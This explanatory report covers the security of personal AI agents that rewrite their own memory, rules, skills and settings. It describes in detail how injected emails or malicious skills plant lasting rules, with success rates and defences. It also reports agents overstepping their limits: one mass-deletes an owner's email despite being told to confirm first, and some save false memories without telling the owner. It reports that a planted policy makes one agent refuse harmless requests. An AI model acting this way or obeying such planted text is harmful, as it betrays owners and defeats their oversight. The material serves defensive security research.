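# Personal AI agents that rewrite their own code and configuration: security and oversight

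## What a personal agent can change about itself

A personal agent is a program that uses a language model to act for one person, the owner, with lasting access to that person's files, accounts and messages. If someone else runs the installation, that person is the operator. Owners mostly talk to their agents through messaging apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The agent runs on an always-on computer, where it reads mail, edits documents, searches the web and runs commands.

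Between conversations, a personal agent keeps notes about its owner, rules for its conduct, written procedures for tasks it has encountered before, and a list of jobs to run at set times. It can edit nearly all of these. Self-modification means any lasting change an agent makes to its own instructions, memory, skills, schedules, settings or source code. It does not change the language model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training.

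People install personal agents in large part because the agents can change themselves. An agent that can record a preference, for example, saves its owner from repeating it. This ability is difficult to secure because the file that holds the preference affects what the agent does later, and the agent may write to that file during a task that includes reading a stranger's email.

### Three projects

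The best known personal agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 and formerly called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that it had more than 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, and over 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the project would live in a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

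OpenClaw changes so quickly that any statement about its behaviour needs a date. On 30 August 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) announced a rewrite by 933 contributors and reported an earlier pace of 106 releases in 230 days. Another version, *v2026.10.1* (OpenClaw, 2026), came out in October.

Nous Research, a lab that also trains its own language models, makes Hermes Agent and promotes it mainly for its ability to modify itself. The *Hermes Agent* page advertises a "closed learning loop" in which the agent writes skills from experience, improves them while using them, and prompts itself at intervals to save what it has learned. The agent runs on anything from a five-dollar rented server to a GPU cluster and connects to more than 15 messaging platforms. OpenClaw's documentation now has a page covering both projects.

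NanoClaw, also open source, gives each agent its own working folder, memory and sandbox, a confined environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. Its introduction, last revised on 5 September 2026, warns that the sandbox does not guarantee that every action is safe. Anthropic's Claude is the default model, but users can choose Codex instead during setup. The project has a migration guide for users moving from NanoClaw v1 or OpenClaw.

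### How an agent runs

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It takes in text and returns text. What makes it look like a continuing assistant is the harness, the ordinary software around the model that builds its prompt, runs its tools and stores its files. Pirch and colleagues traced the cycle that OpenClaw-style agents share, and it goes roughly like this:

1. The harness waits for an event, which may be a message from the owner, a signal from another service, or a timer.
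2. It gathers the agent's identity *I*, the memory *M* that bears on the event, the available tools *T*, the descriptions of installed skills *S* and the recent conversation *C*, and joins them into a system prompt, *p = f(I, M, T, S, C)*. The event itself becomes the user's part of the prompt.
3. The model reads all of this and returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, for example to read a file, search the web or run a shell command.
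4. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and picks its next action. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its limit on steps.
5. The harness sends the final reply to the owner.

Several inputs to *f* come from persistent files, which survive a session and shape later ones. A tool that can write a holiday itinerary to disk can usually write to those files too, so an action in step 4 can change what the harness assembles in step 2 next time. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) calls this the self-modification loop. The loop lets the agent adapt to its owner, but it also lets anyone who can influence what the agent writes affect how it behaves in later sessions.

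Most of the files are plain text in Markdown, a simple formatting style, so changing them takes no programming. The agent also doesn't have to look them up. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a February 2026 guide, explains that OpenClaw puts the text of SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, into the prompt before the model produces its first word.

The owner may never see these changes, because an agent can edit three of its own files and then reply only that the task is done. Pirch and colleagues point out that how much of the intermediate work the owner sees depends on the messaging channel and on how much detail the installation shows.

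### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the model follows as if the owner had written it. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) give the example of an owner who wants a summary of a web page. The page contains hidden instructions to disclose what else is in the agent's context. If the model follows them, it is no longer doing the task the owner gave it.

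Conventional software can solve the equivalent problem by separating commands from data. A database can take a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, and it never runs what the customer typed into the name field. A language model receives the system prompt, the owner's message, the body of an email and the output of a tool through a single channel, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model works with. The markers that separate these parts are also tokens, and attackers can forge them. Training teaches models to give the owner's words more weight than the words of an email, but this is a learned tendency, and a well-written email can sometimes overcome it.

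Better labels would help but would not solve the problem, because owners want an agent to act on what it reads. An owner who says "Deal with the letter from the landlord" is asking the agent to follow some of the landlord's instructions without saying which ones. If a filter removed every instruction from incoming text, the agent could not do the job.

Pirch and colleagues examined four agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all of them put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. They think making models resist manipulation will be infeasible for the foreseeable future. They advise treating the model as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email, and putting the protection somewhere the model can't reach. A harness that depends on the model to detect every attack will eventually carry one out, although attacks succeed much less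 often on some models than on others, and a lower rate is worth having.

### Six layers

An agent can change itself at six layers. The table uses OpenClaw's names, mostly from its *Agent workspace* page as of November 2026. The workspace is the folder that OpenClaw treats as the agent's home.

| Layer | Example | When a change takes effect | Read by the model, or executed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | AGENTS.md (rules), SOUL.md (persona) | By the start of the next session | Read |
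| Memory | MEMORY.md, plus one file of notes per day | MEMORY.md in the next private session; daily notes when the agent opens or searches them | Read |
| Skills | SKILL.md in a folder under skills/ | Once the harness has refreshed its skill list and a matching task comes up | Instructions read; any bundled scripts executed |
| Schedules | A job in OpenClaw's database | At the job's next due time | Timing executed; the job's prompt read, or its command or script executed |
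| Settings | openclaw.json | When the harness reloads its configuration; for some settings, in a new session | Executed: the harness applies them |
| Source code | The program's own files | After a restart, and a rebuild where the program needs one | Executed |

The last column matters most for security. Text that the model reads can only influence what it does. Krebs on Security recounts how Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, had told her OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and in February 2026 watched it mass-delete her email anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her instruction was only one sentence among many in the prompt. OpenClaw's *System prompt* page said in May 2026 that the safety text in the prompt is advisory, and that operators who want enforcement should use tool policy, command approvals and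 sandboxing. Even the Tools section of AGENTS.md has no effect on which tools the agent can use.

Code and settings do the same thing every time, regardless of the model's judgement. A setting that blocks a command still blocks it when a malicious email has persuaded the model to run it. But the model's good judgement may not stop a malicious script either, because the script can run on the computer without the model ever having read it.

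Skills are easy to misunderstand because they can contain both instructions and code. A skill is a folder with written instructions for a task, and sometimes scripts, that the agent loads when the task comes up. In OpenClaw, the prompt at first holds only each skill's name, description and location, and the model opens the full instructions when it judges them relevant. The instructions are not executed as code. As Pirch and colleagues stress, the model chooses the actual tool calls at the time, so the same skill can produce different actions from one use to the next. A script in the folder, however, is an ordinary program. When two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace instead of the one that shipped with the product, so a new file in the workspace can override a built-in skill without changing its files.

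The text the model reads can also differ from the files on disk. OpenClaw shortens long files before adding them to the prompt. As of November 2026, the default limit is 20,000 characters per file (it was 12,000 in May), with a separate limit of 4,000 for USER.md, the file about the owner. If AGENTS.md is over the limit, an owner who finds a rule in it can't be certain the model has received that rule.

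OpenClaw used to wake the agent periodically to read a checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, a text file in the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, the running program no longer reads that file, and periodic checks are now ordinary scheduled jobs stored in a database. Older guides and several research papers still describe the file.

Standing instructions, memory and the agent's own skills are kept in the workspace, while settings, credentials and the job database are kept outside it. OpenClaw's file tools start in the workspace by default, but unless someone has turned on sandboxing, they can reach other parts of the computer through a full file path. According to the May 2026 documentation, the agent could also edit its configuration through a provided tool, except for a few protected entries that govern command approval. In the same documentation, the harness included the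 location of OpenClaw's source code in the prompt so that the agent could inspect it. Pirch and colleagues count agents' direct modification of their own code among the features that distinguish this generation of agents.

### Capability, Identity and Knowledge

Wang, Tu and colleagues sort OpenClaw's persistent files by function. *Capability* is what the agent can do, and consists of the skills folder with its instructions and scripts. *Identity* is who the agent is and how it behaves, and includes SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, USER.md and IDENTITY.md (a small file with the agent's name and style). *Knowledge* is what the agent has learned, and is stored in MEMORY.md.

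The researchers used the three groups, Knowledge, Identity and Capability, to compare attacks, since each is open to different ones. An attacker might add an invented business habit to Knowledge so that an unusual refund looks routine. In Identity, the attacker might add an entry to the owner's profile that presents the attacker's address as a trusted one. An attack on Capability uses a skill that contains something harmful. The researchers tried all three on a live installation, and each made harmful actions much more likely.

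The grouping covers only the first three layers of the table, leaving out schedules, settings and source code. Its categories also overlap. USER.md counts as Identity, yet it mostly holds facts about the owner, and OpenClaw's default instructions have the agent write preferences there as directives. The agent therefore turns knowledge ("The owner likes short replies") into a rule ("Keep replies short") in a file it will read at every later session. The model receives both kinds of sentence in the same prompt, so the distinction is more useful to a person deciding which files an agent should be free to edit.

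### Who or what starts a change

Some changes start with a request from the owner, such as "Call me Sam" or "remember that I'm away in August", though the owner may not think of this as asking the agent to modify itself. Owners rarely name a file or dictate the wording, so the agent still makes most of the choices.

The agent can also decide on a change during a task. OpenClaw's template for AGENTS.md allows the agent to review and update USER.md and MEMORY.md without asking. The template ends with an invitation for the agent to add its own conventions and rules as it learns what works. An agent that follows the template therefore has general permission to edit its standing instructions and doesn't need a specific request. Hermes Agent goes further by writing and revising skills during ordinary work.

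A background process can also initiate changes after a conversation ends. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* page described one such process, a weekly review of the agent's skills. The review is part of a feature called Skill Workshop and runs only when that feature's autonomous mode is set to "auto". In some cases it is harder to say what initiates the change. Nous Research documents that Hermes may save material to memory before a long conversation outgrows the space the model has for it. The harness triggers the save and the model writes the text, without the owner asking for either.

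The origin of a change matters for oversight because it affects how likely the owner is to notice it. Owners expect the changes they asked for. They might spot a change made during a task if they read the agent's messages closely. They may notice a background edit only when the agent starts behaving differently.

An attacker can use the same processes that the agent uses to change itself. Injected text gets one of these processes to write something, most simply by persuading the agent, in the middle of a task, that a supposed fact is worth remembering. The resulting line in MEMORY.md can look just like a legitimate one. Telling them apart requires the change's provenance, which is the record of who or what asked for it and what the agent had read beforehand.

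### The Monday inbox

Suppose an owner writes to the agent: "Every Monday at eight, sort my inbox and draft replies."

An owner's request for a weekly task certainly changes the agent's schedule. In OpenClaw, the agent uses its automations tool to create a job with a weekly time, a time zone and a prompt it writes from the owner's request. OpenClaw's documentation gives a similar example, a project review at 6 a.m. on Mondays, Los Angeles time. The scheduler is part of the harness, so the job survives a restart and doesn't depend on the model's memory. OpenClaw also stores a list of the tools the job may use. The list can include only tools the agent had when it created the job, and the agent can't add to it later. Hermes Agent has an equivalent scheduling tool, which the owner also directs in plain language.

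The sentence also expresses a preference for drafts, which the owner presumably means to send personally. Under OpenClaw's default rules, the agent may well record that preference in USER.md and add a note about the new arrangement to memory. The owner asked for neither edit, though few owners would object.

The agent can change other layers over the next few weeks. After sorting the same kinds of mail several times, it may write itself a skill for the task, with categories and a preferred tone for each correspondent. On Hermes Agent, it could then attach that skill to the Monday job. It may also add a rule to AGENTS.md, such as one that sends newsletters straight to the archive. If the mail account wasn't connected yet, connecting it can involve changing settings and storing credentials. The source code can stay as it is, since the request doesn't require a new version of the program.

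The owner asked for one entry in a schedule, but a month later four layers may have changed, or five if the mail account was new. Most of those edits would be sensible. But if the mail tool can send, the agent is limited to drafting only by the word "draft" in the job's prompt, perhaps repeated in USER.md, which the agent can edit. Each Monday the harness gives the model that prompt together with whatever arrived over the weekend, including messages from strangers, and the same tools for writing to its own files.

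## How an injected instruction becomes permanent

Any of those weekend messages could leave a line in the agent's files that is still there the following Monday. Persistence means that an injected instruction outlasts the session in which the agent read it. The attacker doesn't need access to the owner's computer, because the agent saves the instruction itself.

### From a stranger's note to a standing rule

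Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MemHarmBench*, give the example of an expense report. The owner's records name Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse, but a note from outside tells the agent to name Harbor Clearing in future summaries. The attack then goes through four stages:

1. The agent reads the note while doing a job for its owner.
2. It saves something derived from the note to a persistent file, often in its own words, as a default for expense summaries.
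3. The note disappears and the session ends. In a later session the harness loads the file, or the agent searches its memory and finds the line.
4. The owner asks for a routine expense summary. The request fits the saved rule, so the agent names Harbor Clearing.

The owner receives a complete, tidy summary with one wrong name in it.

An attack can fail at any of these stages. The agent may decline to save the text, save it somewhere it never looks again, or load it and ignore it. Most studies therefore measure both how often the agent makes a lasting write and how often it later takes a harmful action. A high rate on either measure is hard to interpret without the other.

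*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes the saving step as *Mⱼ₊₁ = F(Mⱼ, Cⱼ)*. The memory after session *j* depends on the memory before it and on *Cⱼ*, everything that passed through the session. *Cⱼ* includes the owner's messages and every web page and email the agent opened, and the equation does not require *F* to keep track of the source of each.

The effect of an injected line also depends on which file it is saved in. In OpenClaw, the model sees a false rule in MEMORY.md in every private session, whatever the task, but it may never see a line in the daily notes again.

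### Why a saved instruction is worse than a passing one

An ordinary prompt injection lasts as long as the hostile text stays in the model's context. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary and permanent injections to reflected and stored attacks in web security. In a reflected attack, malicious code reaches a visitor only through a particular request, while in a stored attack the website keeps the code and serves it to later visitors.

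If an injection lasts only one session, an owner who notices something odd can check what the agent has just read. If the agent saved the injected instruction to MEMORY.md, the email it came from may be gone weeks later, and the saved line sits among things the owner really did say. That line may also influence the model more than the email did. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoRedClaw* that poisoned files can enter the system prompt as authoritative guidance, which makes the model more likely to follow them.

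Many defences also work poorly against a saved instruction because they are designed for outside content. They put markers around incoming text or remind the model of the owner's task, but a saved instruction comes from the agent's own memory. *Zombie Agents* tested three defences of this kind, and the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time, only about 10 to 15 percentage points less than with no defence.

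If the agent saves an injected instruction, the attacker also doesn't have to get the timing right. A one-session attack can steal only what the agent can reach during that session. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an email that falsely presents invoice forwarding as the owner's preference. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may forward every invoice from then on.

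The instruction can also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false rule may record what it did, and that record becomes another memory supporting the rule. *MemoryDojo* found such copies in all five memory systems it tested. Gadgil and colleagues saw something similar with Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed a planted rule to add code that reads keys in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. By the second session the project already contained a file with that code, and the model seemed less suspicious of adding more. Deleting the original line may therefore not be enough, and a scheduled job can also restore deleted text.

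### A live test on OpenClaw

The most detailed test on a working installation is the April 2026 study by Wang, Tu and colleagues, who grouped files into the Knowledge, Identity and Capability categories described earlier. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's files, and messaged it through Telegram.

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios. Six involved leaking private data, such as API keys, a passport scan or psychiatric notes, and six involved actions with serious, hard-to-reverse consequences, such as refunding all recent charges, permanently deleting email or ending a contract in the owner's name. They tested four models on 88 cases each, 12 with clean files and 76 with poisoned material, and ran the whole set five times. The poisoning and the harmful request came in separate sessions, except in 12 cases that planted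 a false fact earlier in the same conversation.

Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action without asking for confirmation. Even a clarifying question counted as a successful defence. They also looked for outside evidence of the action, such as an email arriving at the target address or Stripe confirming a refund.

| Model | Clean files | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
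|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 44.2% | 33.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 83.3% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Average | 24.6% | 74.4% | 64.3% | 68.3% |

Even with clean files, the agents carried out the harmful action about a quarter of the time. Poisoning any one group of files raised the average to between 64% and 74%. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate at least tripled whichever group was poisoned.

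Half of the cases in the Knowledge column (12) take place within a single conversation and involve no lasting write, so the column should be read with care. The published breakdown implies an average of about 79% for false facts saved in MEMORY.md and 70% for those planted in the conversation. Saving a false fact made it more effective, most clearly on Opus 4.6.

The researchers also measured the two phases separately. In the next table, "accepted" is the share of attempts in which the agent took in the false material. "Harm" is the share of cases in which the agent did the damage once the material was in place.

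| Model | Knowledge: accepted | Knowledge: harm | Identity: accepted | Identity: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 96.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.5% | 60.0% | 65.4% | 60.8% |

Capability has no separate first phase, since installing a malicious skill already puts the harmful material in place.

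Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4% of the writes to the identity files, and poisoned identity files led to harm 60.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 40%, but the rate measured from start to finish was 33.1%. The figures differ because the 60.8% comes from separate runs, in which the researchers skipped the first phase and loaded finished poisoned text into the files themselves. In the full runs, the second phase started from whatever Opus had written. Dividing 33.1 by 65.4 suggests that only about half of those writes led to harm.

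Opus may have reworded the text or omitted part of it, or it may have accepted mainly the weaker attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test these explanations. Some of the gap could also be chance, since the standard deviations across runs were three to five points. The same multiplication gives a result about 10 points too high for GPT-5.4 and slightly too low for Sonnet 4.5.

A bigger limitation is that, for Knowledge and Identity, the researchers sent their first-phase prompts straight to the agent, as an owner would. The "accepted" columns therefore mostly show whether an agent will save what its apparent owner tells it to, which a good assistant usually should. They don't show how often a stranger's email would get the same content saved. The "harm" columns are more informative because those tests start from files that are already poisoned, regardless of how that happened.

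### Three defences made of text

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model overall, with three defences that each gave it additional text. The first added facts to MEMORY.md, such as the fact that refunds are irreversible. The second added principles to AGENTS.md, such as confirming before acting on outside systems. The third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action. The agent checks whether the owner clearly requested the action, whether it can be undone, and whether euphemisms like "routine" obscure what it does.

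| Defence | Clean files | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| GuardianClaw checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist did far better than the other two against false memories and identities, probably because it makes the model examine the action it is about to take. Facts and principles only add text to the prompt, which the model has to weigh against the poisoned text. But the checklist worked only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it on its own, and the attack success rate stayed between 72% and 83% for all three kinds of poisoning.

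None of the defences did much about malicious skills, because they act on the text that the model reads and not on the code that the computer executes. One test skill looked up an IP address and returned the right answer while its script deleted the agent's workspace in the background. A checklist can make the model think harder about whether to look up an IP address, but the lookup is harmless and the model never sees the deletion. Scripts made up 14 of the 26 Capability cases, so if a defence stopped every text attack but no scripts, 54% of the attacks in this category would still succeed.

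With no defence in place, Opus 4.6 followed malicious text in a skill's instructions only 3.3% of the time, yet it ran the malicious scripts every time. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better on scripts, at 77.1%, because it occasionally read one first and refused to run it. (The study's remaining defence, an instruction to get approval before editing persistent files, blocked most legitimate updates along with the attacks.)

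### Can a stranger get the agent to write?

Newer models have replaced all four that Wang, Tu and colleagues tested. Several later studies also deal with the weakness in the first phase of that work by delivering the attack only through content the agent reads.

Li and colleagues did this in October 2026 with automatically generated cases. On OpenClaw, 55% to 81% of the attacks produced a lasting write, depending on the model. When files were poisoned in advance, 45% to 91% of the attacks led to harm. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only cases that had already worked on a trial agent, OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 20% of the generated write attacks and 46% of the later-harm attacks passed that selection, although some of the rejects were faulty test cases.

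Their comparison between harnesses depends less on that choice. SeClaw, a harness built with security in mind, allowed lasting writes in 13% of cases on average, against 66% for OpenClaw, but it completed fewer of the ordinary tasks (53% against 79%). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allowed them in 27% of cases with Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex allowed them in 65% with GPT-5.4.

Email is the obvious route into a personal agent, since anyone who knows the owner's address can use it. The July memory-injection study *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) put one hostile message into an inbox of harmless ones on a real mail server. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, gave its owner no sign of having done so, and acted on it in a later session.

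On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 87.5% of the attacks met all three conditions when the agent checked mail in the background, and 75.0% did when the owner had asked it to check. The background figures with the same model were 80.4% for NanoClaw and 82.1% for Hermes Agent. Claude Code's software kit with Sonnet 4.6 reached 71.4%. Here too the selection of cases helped the attacker, because the researchers kept only false memories that had changed GPT-5.4's behaviour when planted directly. The figures are therefore better evidence about saving and concealment than about how often a random false memory does harm.

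In another test, the owner also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. The share of attacks that met all three conditions on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%, mostly because the agent revealed the attack in its reply. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so asking for a report protects only owners who read it and delete the false memory.

Two other studies found similar results. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code and found lasting writes in 61.7% to 77.5% of attempts. Rates of effects in later sessions ranged from 30.8% to 92.5%. In *ZoneClaw* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the injected claim in every trial in six of eight test settings, and in 85% and 63% of trials in the other two. Each setting had only 15 trials.

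More reassuringly, Gadgil and colleagues reported in July that they found it difficult to use outside content to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their trusted files. But these attempts were part of an initial exploration, and they give no success rate.

The disagreement is probably due largely to how much work went into the attacks. When Zhang and colleagues tried five kinds of simple, handwritten attack on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, none succeeded. Only the automatically optimised emails worked against both models. Li and colleagues likewise report success rates of no more than 1% for two older collections of test attacks. A crude attempt by a stranger now usually fails against a good model, but a determined attacker can do much better and can prepare the email without access to the victim's agent.

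### What a planted line does later

The newer models in *Bad Memory* look much less safe once the text is in a trusted file. Gadgil and colleagues planted three rules and ran each ten times on every model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never followed the rule that would expose the owner's private SSH key, a login credential. But Opus installed an outdated software package with known vulnerabilities in 90% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in 80%. GPT-5.5 also recommended the credit card named in the third rule every time, while Opus never did. The models were good at rejecting requests that looked like theft but much worse when the requests looked like project settings or a preference.

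An agent can refuse to follow an injected rule and still leave it in place. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the credit-card rule as a likely injection, ignored it and offered to delete it. Since nobody answered, the rule was still there at the end of 90% of the two-attack sequences. That caution is reasonable in an agent that shouldn't edit its owner's files on suspicion alone, but it leaves the rule for the next session, which may run on a cheaper model that is more likely to follow it. In the tests that used only the package rule, GPT-5.2 didn't install the package, but in one documented case it did something worse than leaving the rule in place and copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

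*MemoryDojo* found that a hostile passage often enters an agent's memory without changing its later behaviour. The researchers placed one such passage in a single tool result, then had GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks using each of five add-on memory systems. Before they tuned the attack, some form of the passage entered memory in 61% to 99% of runs, but it changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in only 15% to 46%. One system, Graphiti, stored the passage almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. Even when the passage was retrieved, the agent acted on it no more than about a quarter of the time. Tuning the attack to each memory system raised the share of runs with changed behaviour to between 30% and 71%.

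A well-used memory offers some protection. When the agent had already stored around 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the false instruction had to compete with everything else in memory, and it affected at most about 5% of later tasks, and none with the memory system Letta. With another system, Memora, the attack still worked on at least one later task in 45% of runs.

Summarising helps too. In *Zombie Agents*, attacks succeeded about 77% of the time against agents that stored their raw history, and 15% of the time or less against agents that stored reflections or condensed lessons. The tests used two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. But summarising isn't a real barrier, because the agent records any instruction that survives the rewriting as one of its own lessons.

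Saved rules seem to fade slowly on their own. *MemHarmBench* tracked them through unrelated sessions on Claude Code. Among cases where the agent had kept the rule at the start, adoption with GPT-5 fell from 70% to 60% after four sessions. In the study's main tests, on OpenClaw 2026.7.1 and Claude Code, retained rules from outside content redirected 59% to 76% of later decisions. In 56% of cases, the agent took the attacker's choice, finished the owner's task and showed nothing unusual in its execution. The setup made saving easier than usual, because the owner's first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention.

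A smaller experiment in *MemHarmBench* tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model than those in the paper's main tests. After one exposure to an instruction hidden in a web page image, Haiku chose the attacker's product in 40% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. When the same instruction appeared as plain text, the rate was 42.5%. The experiment covered only one model and a handful of artificial shopping pages, but the results suggest that the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

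### Identity files and real cases

Files differ in how easily an attacker can change them and how much the model relies on them. In tests by Li and colleagues, SOUL.md was the easiest target on OpenClaw, with lasting changes in 71% of attempts. AGENTS.md did the most damage once poisoned, at 78%. The agent reads both files at the start of every session, but it apparently treats its persona (SOUL.md) as less sensitive than its rules (AGENTS.md).

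Malicious text in these files can look like ordinary advice. In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 26 malicious skills that add guidance at start-up and describe destructive operations as good maintenance practice. An owner who later asked for more disk space could lose the version history of active projects. Across six models, the attacks succeeded in 16.0% to 64.2% of tests, and 94% of the skills got past existing scanners. Injected text can also make an agent stop helping. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted an invented policy in an agent's memory, and the agent then refused harmless requests in later sessions.

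Persistent files have already been used in real attacks. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry, that altered SOUL.md and MEMORY.md to stay in place. They also describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package survived restarts by changing Claude Code's memory files and one of its settings. Anthropic blocked that method in version 2.1.50. Changing an agent's settings can also turn off its safeguards.

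### Exposure over a month

The success rates above measure how often an attack works once a hostile item reaches the agent. An owner would rather know the chance that an attack succeeds over weeks of normal use, which depends on how much the agent reads.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent reads 50 untrusted items a day, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. If one item in 500 is hostile and half of the hostile ones work, each item has a 0.1% chance of causing a lasting malicious write. In 30 days the agent reads 1,500 items. The chance that none of them causes such a write is 0.999^1,500, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one does is about 78%.

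The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, which nobody has measured for ordinary inboxes. At 0.01% per item, the chance is about 14% over a month and 84% over a year. The calculation also treats every item as an independent attempt. Real attacks come in batches, and an agent that resists one copy of an email will probably resist the next, which would lower the figure. Some writes also never do harm. If half of them eventually led to a harmful action, the 78% for the month would fall to about 53%.

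## Skills the agent writes for itself

The planted lines in those attacks mostly ended up in memory or identity files, but a personal agent also writes down how to do things. A learned skill is one the agent wrote for itself, rather than one a person wrote or installed from outside. By late 2026, both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent let the agent save learned skills without asking anyone.

### From a finished task to a saved skill

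Suppose the Monday inbox job has run for a few weeks. The owner opens a chat to complain that the drafts are too chatty and that two invoices ended up among the newsletters. The agent sorts the mail again. Its first search misses half the invoices, but a second finds them all. The agent then rewrites the drafts in a plainer tone.

Under the rules on OpenClaw's *Self-learning* page of late November 2026, that conversation can produce a skill. OpenClaw queues a review when a conversation reaches 10 model iterations (passes through the agent's read-and-act cycle) since its last review. The review normally starts once no agent has been active for 30 seconds. Runs of scheduled jobs don't count toward the 10, so the Monday job never triggers a review by itself, but the owner's complaint and the work that followed it can.

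The review is a copy of the conversation with one more instruction at the end. The same model receives the same system prompt, tool list and history, which keeps the cost down because the provider has already cached most of that text. All the usual tools appear in the list, but the only one that works is skill_workshop, which manages learned skills. If the model tries to send a message or run a command, it gets a note that the tool isn't available.

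The model first lists the skills the agent has learned, then may make at most one change. It is supposed to make one only if the owner will ask for this kind of task again and the next run would otherwise go wrong or repeat work. The lesson has to come from a correction, a method the agent found by trial and error, or a mistake in an existing skill. Details of a single order or booking stay in the conversation. Most OpenClaw reviews are expected to change nothing.

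Here the model might write a skill called inbox-triage, with a one-line description and steps to search for invoices the second way, keep them separate from newsletters, and draft replies in two or three plain sentences.

OpenClaw checks the draft before saving it. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* page, also from late November, the skill's name must match its folder, the main file must stay under 40,000 bytes by default, and supporting files must go into one of four folders, including one for scripts. A security scanner also looks for dangerous patterns. If it finds a critical problem, such as a password in the text, OpenClaw refuses to save the draft and reports the file, line and rule. These checks don't assess the quality of the procedure.

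The finished skill goes into OpenClaw's folder for learned skills, which is outside the workspace. In June it still went into the workspace's own skills folder. From the next turn on, OpenClaw can list the skill in the prompt like any other, and when the job to sort the inbox runs the following Monday, the model can open the skill and follow it.

The agent doesn't always wait for a review. It can correct a learned skill in the middle of a task or save a new one straight after difficult work, and the owner can ask for one with the command /learn. But sandboxed sessions don't have the tool for writing skills, so if the owner follows the usual security advice and turns on sandboxing, the agent learns no skills in those sessions.

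### From proposals to automatic changes

OpenClaw changed its mind about approval within a few months. The table follows its documentation through 2026.

| Date of documentation | Background learning by default | What a background review could do | Scanner on those changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Off | Propose a change, or write it if the operator had chosen automatic approval | Yes |
| 24 June | Off | Propose a change | Yes |
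| 15 July | Off | Propose a change | Yes |
| 20 September | On for new installations | Edit learned skills directly, with file and shell tools | No |
| 28 November | On | Make one change through skill_workshop | Yes |

In May, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* page described an experimental add-on that was off by default. One part mechanically detected phrases such as "from now on" and "next time" and turned the owner's sentence into a proposed skill. A model with no tools also reviewed recent work at intervals. Operators could let the add-on write skills automatically. OpenClaw advised against this where "the model frequently handles hostile web/email content", a description that comes close to fitting an agent that sorts its owner's inbox.

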